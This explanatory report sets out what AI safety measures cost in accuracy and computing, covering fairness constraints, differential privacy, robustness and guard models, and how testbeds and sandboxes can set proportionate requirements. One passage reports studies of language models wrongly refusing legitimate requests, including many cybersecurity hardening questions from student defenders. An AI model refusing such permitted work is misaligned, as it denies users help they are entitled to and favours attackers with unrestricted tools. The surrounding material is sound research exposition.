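# What AI safety measures cost in accuracy and computing, and how testbeds and regulatory sandboxes can set the right level

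## What does a safety measure cost, and how is the cost measured?

A safety measure for an artificial intelligence system is a change to the system, or to how people use it, that makes some harm less likely or less severe. Most such systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Developers adjust those numbers using example data during training, and the finished model produces answers during inference. Safety measures can act at either stage. A bank may constrain a lending model so that its error rates are similar for men and women, which is one form of group fairness. A hospital may train a model on patient records under differential privacy (DP), which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what the trained model does. The makers of a camera system may want adversarial robustness, the ability to keep giving correct outputs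 when someone has altered the inputs to mislead it. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run a separate classifier, or guard, that screens requests and answers.

Each of these safety measures can make the system worse at something else, or more expensive to build and run. The loss ranges from almost nothing to severe, and much of the variation depends on how well the engineers did their work.

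### The kinds of cost, and who bears them

The cost that researchers discuss most is lost accuracy, where accuracy is the share of test cases a model gets right. Writing for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in 2019, Binns and Gallo described a lender that removes postcodes from a credit model because they can stand in for race. Postcodes may also carry legitimate information about job security, so removing them can make the model's estimates of credit risk worse. The lender then makes more bad loans and turns down some applicants who would have repaid. A related loss in language models, called the *safety tax*, occurs when safety training reduces general capability.

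The developer pays for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often given in floating-point operations (FLOPs). More operations use more electricity. In a small experiment, *Towards Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2021) found that training at the strongest privacy setting took nearly 18 times the energy of ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. The ordinary training runs used less than two watt-hours, so the ratio may not hold for large models. Measuring a safety measure's effects also takes energy. The experiments behind *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) covered four algorithms at ten levels of privacy noise and used about 64,000 hours of processor time and 28,800 kilowatt-hours.

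Inference overhead is the extra computation that a safeguard adds each time a deployed model answers. The operator pays for the hardware and the user waits longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes safeguards ranging from light probes that read a model's internal state with minimal delay to full language models that check every message. It also covers human review of flagged messages, which may handle ambiguous cases better but is slow, hard to scale, and requires people to read what users wrote.

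Users bear the burden of false refusals, in which a model or its safeguards block a legitimate request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models during a competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests (counting vague or evasive answers as refusals) and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The three models dated from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The uneven burden is a more lasting concern, because an attacker with an unrestricted model meets no refusals. Developers now advertise lower false-refusal rates with each new model, but *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 leading models on biology research prompts, notes that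 these claims have no shared evidence base for scientific work.

Some safety measures need extra data. To check whether a model makes more errors for one ethnic group than another, the tester normally needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the test set, and Binns and Gallo point out that collecting this information takes away some of their privacy. More data can also remove a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If a model does badly on a minority because it has seen few examples, adding examples can improve both, but this reduces privacy. Such trade-offs are common. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) examined every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and gave examples of each one in a pair harming the other. A study that reports only accuracy will miss these trade-offs.

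### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a road authority wants software to read traffic signs from camera images. Vandals sometimes put stickers on signs, and a sticker that barely affects how a person reads a sign can make a model mistake it for a different one. The engineers build four configurations of the software and test each on ordinary signs and on tampered ones. All the figures are hypothetical.

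| Configuration | Ordinary signs read correctly | Tampered signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A (no protection) | 96% | 40% |
| B | 94% | 70% |
| C | 92% | 65% |
| D | 89% | 80% |

B beats C on both measures, so the authority has no reason to choose C, judged on these alone. No design in the table beats A, B or D on both. Those three form the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) applies the same idea to prediction errors across two groups of people. A model is on the frontier if no other model does at least as well on each group's error and on the gap between them, and strictly better on at least one of the three.

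An engineer who had built only A and C would report that protection lowers accuracy by four points, but two of those points are lost because C is a poor design. B is two points more accurate than C on ordinary signs and five points more accurate on tampered ones. Designers face a trade-off only on the frontier, where no available design improves one goal without worsening another. The rate of exchange can change quickly along the frontier. Moving from A to B adds fifteen points of protection for each point of accuracy lost, while moving from B to D adds two.

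Inefficient designs like C are common in practice. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods for making models fairer on eight decision tasks. In 25% of the scenarios, the method lowered both fairness and performance. Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict, which makes them slow. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards on the same examples with and without the reasoning and held everything else fixed. The reasoning did not improve accuracy. Na adds that the available tests may be too easy to show a benefit, so removing the reasoning could reduce accuracy in ways these tests don't detect.

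Real measurements also show that each further gain in safety can take more computing than the last. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies groups of language models that work together, where one model's mistake can spread to the rest. Moving from a light checking mode to a moderate one raised the share of tasks completed safely from 32% to 88%, while the text processed per safe completion rose from about 12,700 tokens (word fragments) to 21,200. The strictest mode reached 93% at 57,600 tokens, so the last five percentage points took more than four times as many extra tokens as the first 56.

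A measured frontier includes only the designs that somebody has tried. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) criticises earlier work for searching within one class of models, which can miss better designs outside it. Fallah and colleagues show that a designer who estimates a model from a finite sample should also expect to fall short of the true frontier, and that one group's error can rise while the other's falls. A claim that some level of protection lowers accuracy by five points is therefore best read as an upper bound, subject to measurement error, because a better configuration could reduce the loss.

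The frontier shows the available trade-offs, but someone still has to choose among them. The ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, a 2020 draft, suggested plotting candidate systems on a graph of accuracy against privacy, with minimum levels marked, for the senior manager who has to approve one. If the road authority required 90% accuracy on ordinary signs and 75% on tampered ones, none of its four configurations would pass. In that situation, the ICO advised looking for other methods or data, reformulating the problem, or not using AI for it.

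### Cost compared with what?

The cost of a safety measure is a difference from a baseline, and the baseline is easy to leave unstated. Configuration B reads 94% of ordinary signs and 70% of tampered ones correctly. Compared with the unprotected model A, it loses two percentage points on ordinary signs and gains thirty on tampered ones. Suppose last year's protected model scored 91% and 55%. Compared with that model, B is better on both counts, and the protection seems to cost nothing. Suppose also that the authority's staff now read the images by eye. They get 88% of ordinary signs right, because they are tired and have many images to read, and 95% of tampered ones. Replacing them with B gains six points on ordinary signs but loses twenty-five on tampered ones, which is a large loss in safety.

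Each of these baselines is valid for a different question. Comparing with the unprotected model isolates the effect of the measure itself, which is what engineers generally want. *PGuard* (2026), for instance, reports a guard's overhead relative to the same model running without it, on the same processor under full load. Comparing with last year's model shows a customer whether an upgrade is worth having. Comparing with the existing human process matters most to the people the system will act on, so the ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* advises organisations to document how they might compare human and algorithmic accuracy.

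A method's computing requirements can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method that needs about two forward and two backward passes through the model at each step. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) needs one of each, so the method roughly doubles the computation. But it is about 5.5 times more efficient than two rival safety methods that search for a fresh attack at every step. An advocate could correctly quote either figure.

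### What a benchmark score can hide

Most figures for lost accuracy come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. Errors in the key can make the measured loss wrong. Imagine 1,000 past job applicants, of whom managers unfairly rejected 50. A model that copies the managers' decisions scores 100% against the record, while a model that judges every applicant correctly scores 95%. Fairness then appears to lower accuracy by five percentage points, although it corrected 50 mistakes. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false one for this reason, when the data used to measure both are biased. That goes too far as a general rule, since some labels are sound, but a reported loss needs a check on where the labels came from.

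Average accuracy also hides rare harms. If one sign in a thousand is a no-entry sign on a motorway exit, a model that misreads every one of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A test set of 500 images probably contains no such sign. A score of 94% on that test set would also have a margin of error of about two points either way, as large as the difference between configurations A and B.

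Researchers often leave such margins out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language models, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the benchmark could barely tell them apart. A saturated benchmark may therefore fail to show that a safety measure has worsened a model's performance.

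### Testbeds, sandboxes and proportionate requirements

People can gather better evidence on costs in a testbed, a technical facility or environment for measuring AI systems under controlled conditions. A testbed has no legal effect of its own. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) says that testbeds produce mostly technical evidence and do not need a regulator to take part.

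A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a company develops or tests a system under a regulator's supervision, often in real conditions, and gets guidance on how the law applies. The regulator may relax some rules during that time, but the European Commission explicitly says a sandbox can exist without this.

A risk-proportionate requirement is stricter when the harm it is meant to prevent is more likely or more severe. The road signs show why both matter. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require configuration D's level of protection or accept B's. If every misread sign did equal harm, D would be better only where vandals had tampered with more than a third of all signs. If misreading a tampered sign did a hundred times the harm of misreading an ordinary one, D would be better once vandals had tampered with about one sign in 200.

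A testbed can supply the percentages in the table, but not the rate of tampering on real roads or the harm that follows a misreading. A supervised trial may reveal something about both. The regulator has to decide how much protection to require, given the accuracy lost and the extra computing needed. The European Commission warns that lenient rules leave society exposed, while overly stringent ones deter investment and stifle innovation.

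## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

Making a model fairer can make it less accurate. The size of the loss depends first on which definition of fairness people choose, but also on whether the data are accurate, how engineers impose the fairness requirement, and how good the model was to begin with.

### Three definitions

Consider a lender that accepts or rejects loan applicants from two groups, A and B. An applicant is qualified if they would repay. Much of the research on group fairness uses one of three requirements:

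- *Demographic parity*: the lender accepts the same share of each group, so P(accept | A) = P(accept | B).
- *Equal opportunity*: the lender accepts the same share of the qualified applicants in each group, so P(accept | qualified, A) = P(accept | qualified, B). This share is the true positive rate, or recall.
- *Equalized odds*: the lender satisfies equal opportunity and also accepts the same share of the unqualified applicants in each group (the false positive rate).

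Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in A and 30 in B, and the lender can predict perfectly who is qualified. It lends to all 80 qualified applicants and no one else, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds with 100% accuracy. But it violates demographic parity, because it accepts 50% of A and 30% of B.

To reach demographic parity, the lender could accept 40 people from each group. It would then reject ten qualified applicants from A and accept ten unqualified ones from B. Those 20 errors in 200 decisions lower accuracy to 90%. No other equal number of acceptances does better. Between 30 and 50 per group, accepting one more person from each group removes one error in A and adds one in B, so the total stays at 20. The lender can only choose how the errors are divided between the groups. At 50 per group, all 20 are loans to people in B who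 will not repay, and at 30, all 20 are refusals of people in A who would have repaid. Accepting 40 from each group also breaks equal opportunity, since the lender now accepts 80% of the qualified people in A and 100% of those in B.

Equal opportunity usually lowers accuracy when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the lender's model finds 45 of the 50 qualified applicants in A and wrongly accepts 5 others. In B it finds 21 of the 30 and wrongly accepts 4. Its true positive rate is 90% in A and 70% in B, and its 23 errors give it an accuracy of 88.5%. To raise the true positive rate in B to 90%, the lender lowers the score that applicants from B need. The model then accepts six more qualified people and, say, ten more unqualified ones, and accuracy falls to 86.5%.

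Equalized odds would lower accuracy further. The lender now accepts 10% of the unqualified applicants in A and 20% of those in B. It could equalize these rates by accepting five more unqualified people from A, which would lower accuracy to 84% without helping anyone in B. Cruz and Hardt (2023) note in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that exact equality can keep all but one group below its best accuracy, because the lender has to randomize some decisions. In their example, allowing a gap of five percentage points removed the need to randomize.

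### Why a constraint costs accuracy, and when it adds some

A fairness requirement limits the designer to models that satisfy it, and the most accurate of these cannot be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. On the same data, the highest achievable accuracy therefore either falls or stays the same. It stays the same when the most accurate model already satisfies the requirement, as a perfect predictor does when the requirement is equal opportunity.

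This argument applies only to the best possible models. Another model can improve under a constraint because it already had room to improve. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods scored higher on test data than ordinary models of the same type. They suggest that one reason may be the extra computing those methods use.

The argument also assumes that the data are accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies what happens when the records misrepresent one group. One of its examples, in round numbers, has two groups of 180 people. In each group, 90 people look promising on paper, and 60 of them would repay a loan. Of the other 90, only 30 would. The most accurate rule is to accept only the promising applicants, which gives the right answer for 120 of the 180 people in each group.

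Now suppose that a random two thirds of the people in B who would repay are missing from the lender's records. Among the promising people in B, the records then include 20 who repaid and 30 who did not. A model that minimizes errors on these records will reject everyone in B.

| Rule for group B | Accuracy on the lender's records | Accuracy on real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 75% | 50% |
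| Accept the promising | 67% | 67% |

Requiring equal opportunity corrects the mistake. Because the repayers went missing at random, a lender that accepts the promising applicants still accepts two thirds of the recorded repayers in B (20 of 30), the same share as in A (60 of 90). This rule therefore passes the fairness check even on the faulty records. Rejecting everyone in B fails the check unless the lender also rejects everyone in A, which would add more errors than it prevents. If measured on the faulty records, accuracy in B would appear to fall by eight percentage points because of the fairness requirement, when it actually rises by 17.

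Demographic parity would not work here, because the sensible rule accepts 42% of the recorded applicants in B and 50% of those in A. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule under a wider range of biases than either of the other two requirements, including cases where the data mislabel repayers in B as defaulters.

Their proof needs strong assumptions. The two groups must truly have equal shares of qualified people, the best rule must err equally often in both, the data on A must be sound, and the lender must have unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend the result to any data distribution and any class of models. They still require the most accurate model in the class to be fair on the true data, so the guarantee does not apply when real differences between the groups make that model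 unfair.

A few experiments have tested the idea on real people's biased judgements. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used data on 856 school students whose results human annotators had guessed. They trained models on the guesses and scored the models against both the guesses and the actual results. Fairness and accuracy conflicted on the guesses but improved together on the actual results. In an experiment in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), researchers primed annotators to judge male students unfairly. Several fairness methods then looked better on the annotators' labels than on the real exam results. Datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small, so these experiments show that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

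### Where engineers can intervene

Engineers can impose a fairness requirement by changing the training data, the training objective or the decision threshold. These options differ in how much computing they take and in when they require data on each person's group.

Changing the data can mean resampling it, reweighting it, or altering the features so that they reveal less about group membership. In Cruz and Hardt's timings, these methods took longer than ordinary training but stayed within the same order of magnitude. They require access to the training data, so a bank that buys a finished model cannot use them, as Defrance and colleagues point out. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), drawing mostly on experience at LinkedIn, warn in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* that changing the data also takes detailed knowledge of every feature, which makes it hard to repeat across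 a large company.

Changing the objective means adding a penalty or a constraint during training, and the computing this takes varies greatly. One method that Cruz and Hardt tested, FairGBM, added little to the training time. Two others, which train many versions of a model, took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training and were given 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. Methods that change the objective usually need group data for training but can do without it once the model is in use. The method in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) needs no group data, but it trains a neural network twice and so doubles the carbon footprint of training. Engineers do not have to search for good settings, which offsets part of that increase.

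Changing the threshold means giving each group its own cut-off score. The model does not need retraining, and once it has scored the applicants, finding the cut-offs usually takes a few seconds. But the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision, which is often impractical and sometimes illegal. Fallah and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex. Lenders may therefore be unable to use the method that needs the least computing. The law can restrict the use of group data even for detecting bias.

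Hsu and colleagues suggest finding out how much each level of access to group data can improve fairness before asking for more access. For instance, a small sample of volunteers who state their ethnicity may be enough to tune a model for fairness.

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on separate thresholds, and Cruz and Hardt tested those claims with 11,000 models on six datasets. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers applied the fairness methods to base models of different quality and held thresholds to exact equality while allowing other methods some slack. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt reset each fair model's thresholds for maximum accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its thresholds to reach each level of fairness. It matched or beat all the other models in every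 comparison.

This fits an older theoretical result that thresholds are close to optimal when the underlying scores are close to the best possible. The experiments covered only tabular data, such as census records. For images, the best evidence comes from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which compared methods on seven datasets and found that well-tuned ordinary training often matched or beat specialized fairness methods. RandAug, a technique that randomly distorts training images and has no fairness goal, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Hsu and colleagues tested nearly 400 variations on ten datasets and similarly found that a plain tree-based model was often both fairer and more accurate than neural networks with fairness methods. An organisation that wants a fair model should therefore start by choosing and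 tuning an ordinary model well.

Few researchers report how much computing their methods use alongside fairness and accuracy. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviewed methods designed to make models fair to both groups and individuals, and found only one study that systematically analysed fairness, accuracy and computing together.

### How large are the losses in practice?

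The best-known evidence that the loss can be negligible is *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020). The paper covers four programmes with too few resources to help everyone. A Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The other two programmes had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, California, and which school projects on a crowdfunding site to support.

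Before any correction, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall, then tested the thresholds on data from a later period. Fairness improved substantially, while precision, the share of selected cases that truly needed help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84.

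Rodolfa and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A programme that can help only a few people picks from the top of the ranking, where most candidates in every group are in need, so replacing some people from one group with people from another changes precision very little. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, or where the data predict need much better for one group than for another. Their finding therefore gives more reason for optimism about programmes that ration help than about a lender that accepts most applicants.

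In US census data, the accuracy lost by making a model fairer varied with the state and the income cut-off. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained models to predict whether people in each state earned more than $50,000, then adjusted the thresholds to reach demographic parity by race. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. In data from 1994, when the median income was $26,000, the loss was significantly larger for cut-offs near $25,000 than for those near $50,000. A model that achieved parity in one state often lost it when applied to another, although parity held up well from 2014 to 2018.

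The loss of accuracy also depends on the method, so testing only one can make fairness seem to require a larger loss than it does. In the national data, an unconstrained model was 81.7% accurate, and the share of white people it predicted to be high earners was 17.7 percentage points above the share of Black people. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy to 79.2%. A method that rewrites the data to hide group membership lowered accuracy further, to 78.7%, and still left a gap of 16.6 points.

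*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports the largest losses. The study applied one threshold method across eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. Its most striking results come from a dataset of 18,692 US law students, where three models predicted who would pass the bar exam. The gap in selection rates between racial groups fell by 96 to 97% in all three models.

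| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |

Gradient boosting lost almost 16 percentage points of accuracy, while the random forest lost one. The fairness requirement accounts for only part of these losses. The original models used a standard threshold, while the adjusted ones maximized *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to people who pass and people who fail, regardless of how many are in each group. If most students pass, this change can lower ordinary accuracy even with no fairness requirement. Narla acknowledges this but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. The random forest's small loss is also less impressive than it looks, because when Narla required equalized odds instead, it closed only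 10% of the gap, while the other two models closed 89% and 97%.

Elsewhere in the study, the accuracy lost ranged from 0.071 to 0.133 on health survey data and was at most 0.035 on criminal justice and census data. The method widened the fairness gap in three of the four cases where the original gap was below 0.05, and narrowed it in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap was above 0.2. Tiny groups distorted some of these results. The criminal justice test set had one Native American defendant, so one prediction could move that group's selection rate from 0 to 100%. Among groups of at least 30 people, the method narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps.

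Narla's lending results show that a fairness score can improve in an unhelpful way. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After a fairness adjustment, the two rates were nearly equal, but only because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the true default rate of 20%.

These studies don't show whether a better algorithm could have avoided the losses. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) calculated the highest accuracy that any model could reach at a given level of fairness. They compared existing methods with this ceiling on two standard datasets, one about income and one about reoffending. The best methods came close to it, so a better algorithm could not avoid most of the remaining loss on these datasets. The researchers trained and tested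 on the same full datasets to remove sampling error, so real projects with limited data will do worse.

Better data can raise the ceiling. Wang and colleagues deleted 10% of the feature values for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other. The ceiling fell as they deleted more of the second group's data, because a model that must treat both groups alike is limited by the group it has less information about. In that situation, collecting the missing data would help more than a new algorithm.

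### Is the trade-off real?

Some researchers object to the idea of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because biased labels can make a fairer model look less accurate, as in the earlier job applicant example. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) adds that researchers routinely acknowledge this bias and then treat the labels as correct when they measure accuracy.

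In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) develop this objection with a causal model. They imagine a world in which attributes such as race and sex have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. In that world, the groups have equal shares of qualified people. All the usual fairness requirements can hold at once, and fairness is compatible with accuracy. They adjust data to resemble that world and report that both results held on simulated data and on US mortgage records.

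The objection is strong where labels record somebody's judgement, as hiring and arrest records do, but weaker where they record an outcome that matters in itself, such as whether a borrower defaults. Even if one group has lower savings because of discrimination, lower savings can still make a borrower more likely to default. A lender that ignores this will make more bad loans, and some of the borrowers will be worse off as a result. Correcting the labels does not remove that loss, though society may have good reasons to accept it or compensate for it.

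Correct labels would not remove the need to choose either, because resources are limited. Suppose the lender with the perfect predictor has money for only 40 loans to the 80 qualified applicants. Under equal opportunity, it lends to 25 people from A and 15 from B, so every qualified applicant has a 50% chance. Under demographic parity, it lends to 20 from each group, which gives qualified applicants a 40% chance in A and a 67% chance in B. Both policies lend only to people who will repay, so they are equally precise, but the lender must still decide which qualified applicants to turn down.

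Most predictors are far from perfect, and more data will not always fix them. Ding and colleagues contrast census predictions with image recognition, where enough good data can push errors towards zero for every group. Nobody can predict a person's income perfectly from their age, education and occupation, so any model will misjudge some people, and the designer's choices affect which ones.

Fallah and colleagues studied how a designer should spend a data-collection budget when one model must serve two groups. The gap between the model the designer wants and the one they get shrinks roughly with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. If the same characteristics predict repayment in both groups, a lender should collect more data on the group whose errors it gives more weight and whose characteristics vary more. If different characteristics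 matter in each group, it should move towards equal samples, even when it cares more about errors in one group. A lender that samples applicants as they arrive will have little data on a small minority, and such groups can also lose the most accuracy under differential privacy.

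## What does protecting training data cost in accuracy and computing?

A language model can memorize parts of its training data and later repeat them to a stranger. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data they used to fine-tune four small models. They then gave each model the text that preceded each planted item. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the items that had appeared ten times in the data. Differential privacy makes such leaks less likely, but it can lower accuracy and often takes much more computing than ordinary training.

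### The definition

Let A be an algorithm that trains a model, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Under differential privacy, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. The allowance δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, so developers set it very low, often below one divided by the number of records.

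Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73% if ε is 1, 88% if ε is 2, and 99.97% if ε is 8. These are worst-case limits, and known attacks often fall far short of them. Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted items from models trained at ε = 3, 5 or 8, so their test showed no benefit from the stricter settings, though a stronger attack might show one.

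The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each hospital visit is one record, a patient with ten visits has weaker protection than a patient with one. Two systems with the same ε can therefore protect people very differently.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeats a short cycle. The computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the adjustment to each parameter (the numbers inside the model) that would reduce the error. It then adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. The standard private version, called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this cycle as follows:

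1. Select a random batch of about B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every number in the average. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC/B.
6. Update the model with the noisy average.

Clipping limits how much any one example can move the model, and the noise hides whatever influence remains. Accounting software adds up the privacy loss over all training steps and finds the smallest noise level σ that keeps the total within the chosen ε and δ.

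In a model with one parameter, a batch of four examples might have gradients of 0.5, 0.8, −0.2 and 6, which average 1.775. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the 6 to 1 and the average to 0.525. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, about half the clipped average. If the batch had 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the clipped average would still be 0.525, but the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 0.00025, which is why private training needs very large batches.

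Clipping can lower accuracy by reducing the influence of the examples the model could learn most from, and noise can lower it by sending some updates in the wrong direction. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, noise caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%, Llama 3.2 1B scored 79% after ordinary fine-tuning, 81% with clipping alone and 47% with clipping and noise at ε = 5.

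Noise also harms larger models more, because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter while clipping limits the signal to a fixed length. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the noise in a layer grows relative to the signal with the square root of the layer's width, so making every layer four times as wide doubles the relative noise.

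Developers often save computing by finding a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) on a small model and reusing it on a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang found that the usual rules for doing this fail under differential privacy (DP). They instead match the small model's noise-to-signal ratio to the large model's, layer by layer. Learning rates chosen this way worked at least as well as rates tuned separately for each large model and took much less computing to find.

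### How to divide a computing budget

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how a model's error depends on its size, data and training compute. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out such laws for private training. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with no noise at all. They counted training compute with a standard approximation:

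FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the batch size must halve something else, such as the number of parameters, training steps or tokens per example. Private training needs large batches, so the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model for the same compute. At 10²² FLOPs, McKenna and colleagues put the best private model at about 100 million parameters and the best ordinary one at about 10 billion. A common guideline for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but they found that a good ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 is usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

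Some of the accuracy loss and extra compute attributed to privacy therefore comes from using settings meant for ordinary training. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended configuration with three plausible alternatives that each used 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Their configuration matched the best alternative with a fifth of the compute. It matched the one closest to ordinary practice, a large model with a batch size of 1,295, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Like configuration C in the road-sign example, that alternative is well inside the Pareto frontier.

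Better settings cannot eliminate all of the accuracy loss and extra computing. More compute allows larger batches, but when the dataset is fixed, larger batches use each person's record more often, so the privacy accounting requires more total noise. Eventually, the added noise nearly cancels the benefit of larger batches. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little further improvement beyond about 10²⁰ FLOPs and 114 million parameters. Further improvement would require data from more people or a larger ε, which means weaker privacy. Ordinary training has no comparable limit at this scale.

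The researchers estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, a loose privacy limit (ε of about 10) and 10²³ FLOPs. No hospital or bank has data on that many people, so most organisations with sensitive data can only fine-tune a model someone else has trained.

To derive these laws, the researchers ran every experiment with a batch size of 1,024 and assumed that they could predict the results for larger batches from the ratio of noise to batch size. They think this assumption may understate the benefit of large batches. Google has since tested the approach at a much larger scale.

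### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma 1B, a billion-parameter model that was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ of about one in nine billion. Google used a modified version of the scaling laws to choose the settings, and the final training error was within 1% of the prediction.

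Each update to VaultGemma used an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For each batch, 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times over. For each parameter, the total noise was 0.614 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, this gives a noise vector about 4% as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. With a batch of only 1,024 sequences, the same total noise would be 19 times as long as that gradient. Real average gradients are shorter than this maximum because gradients from different examples partly cancel out, so VaultGemma's noise was more than 4% of the length of its real average gradient.

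Training took 100,000 steps, so the model processed

517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 53 trillion tokens.

The dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so the model processed each one about four times on average. By the formula above, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Google's ordinary model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The private model therefore processed about 26 times as many tokens but scored lower on every test in Google's comparison. The table shows four of those tests and includes scores for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

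| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

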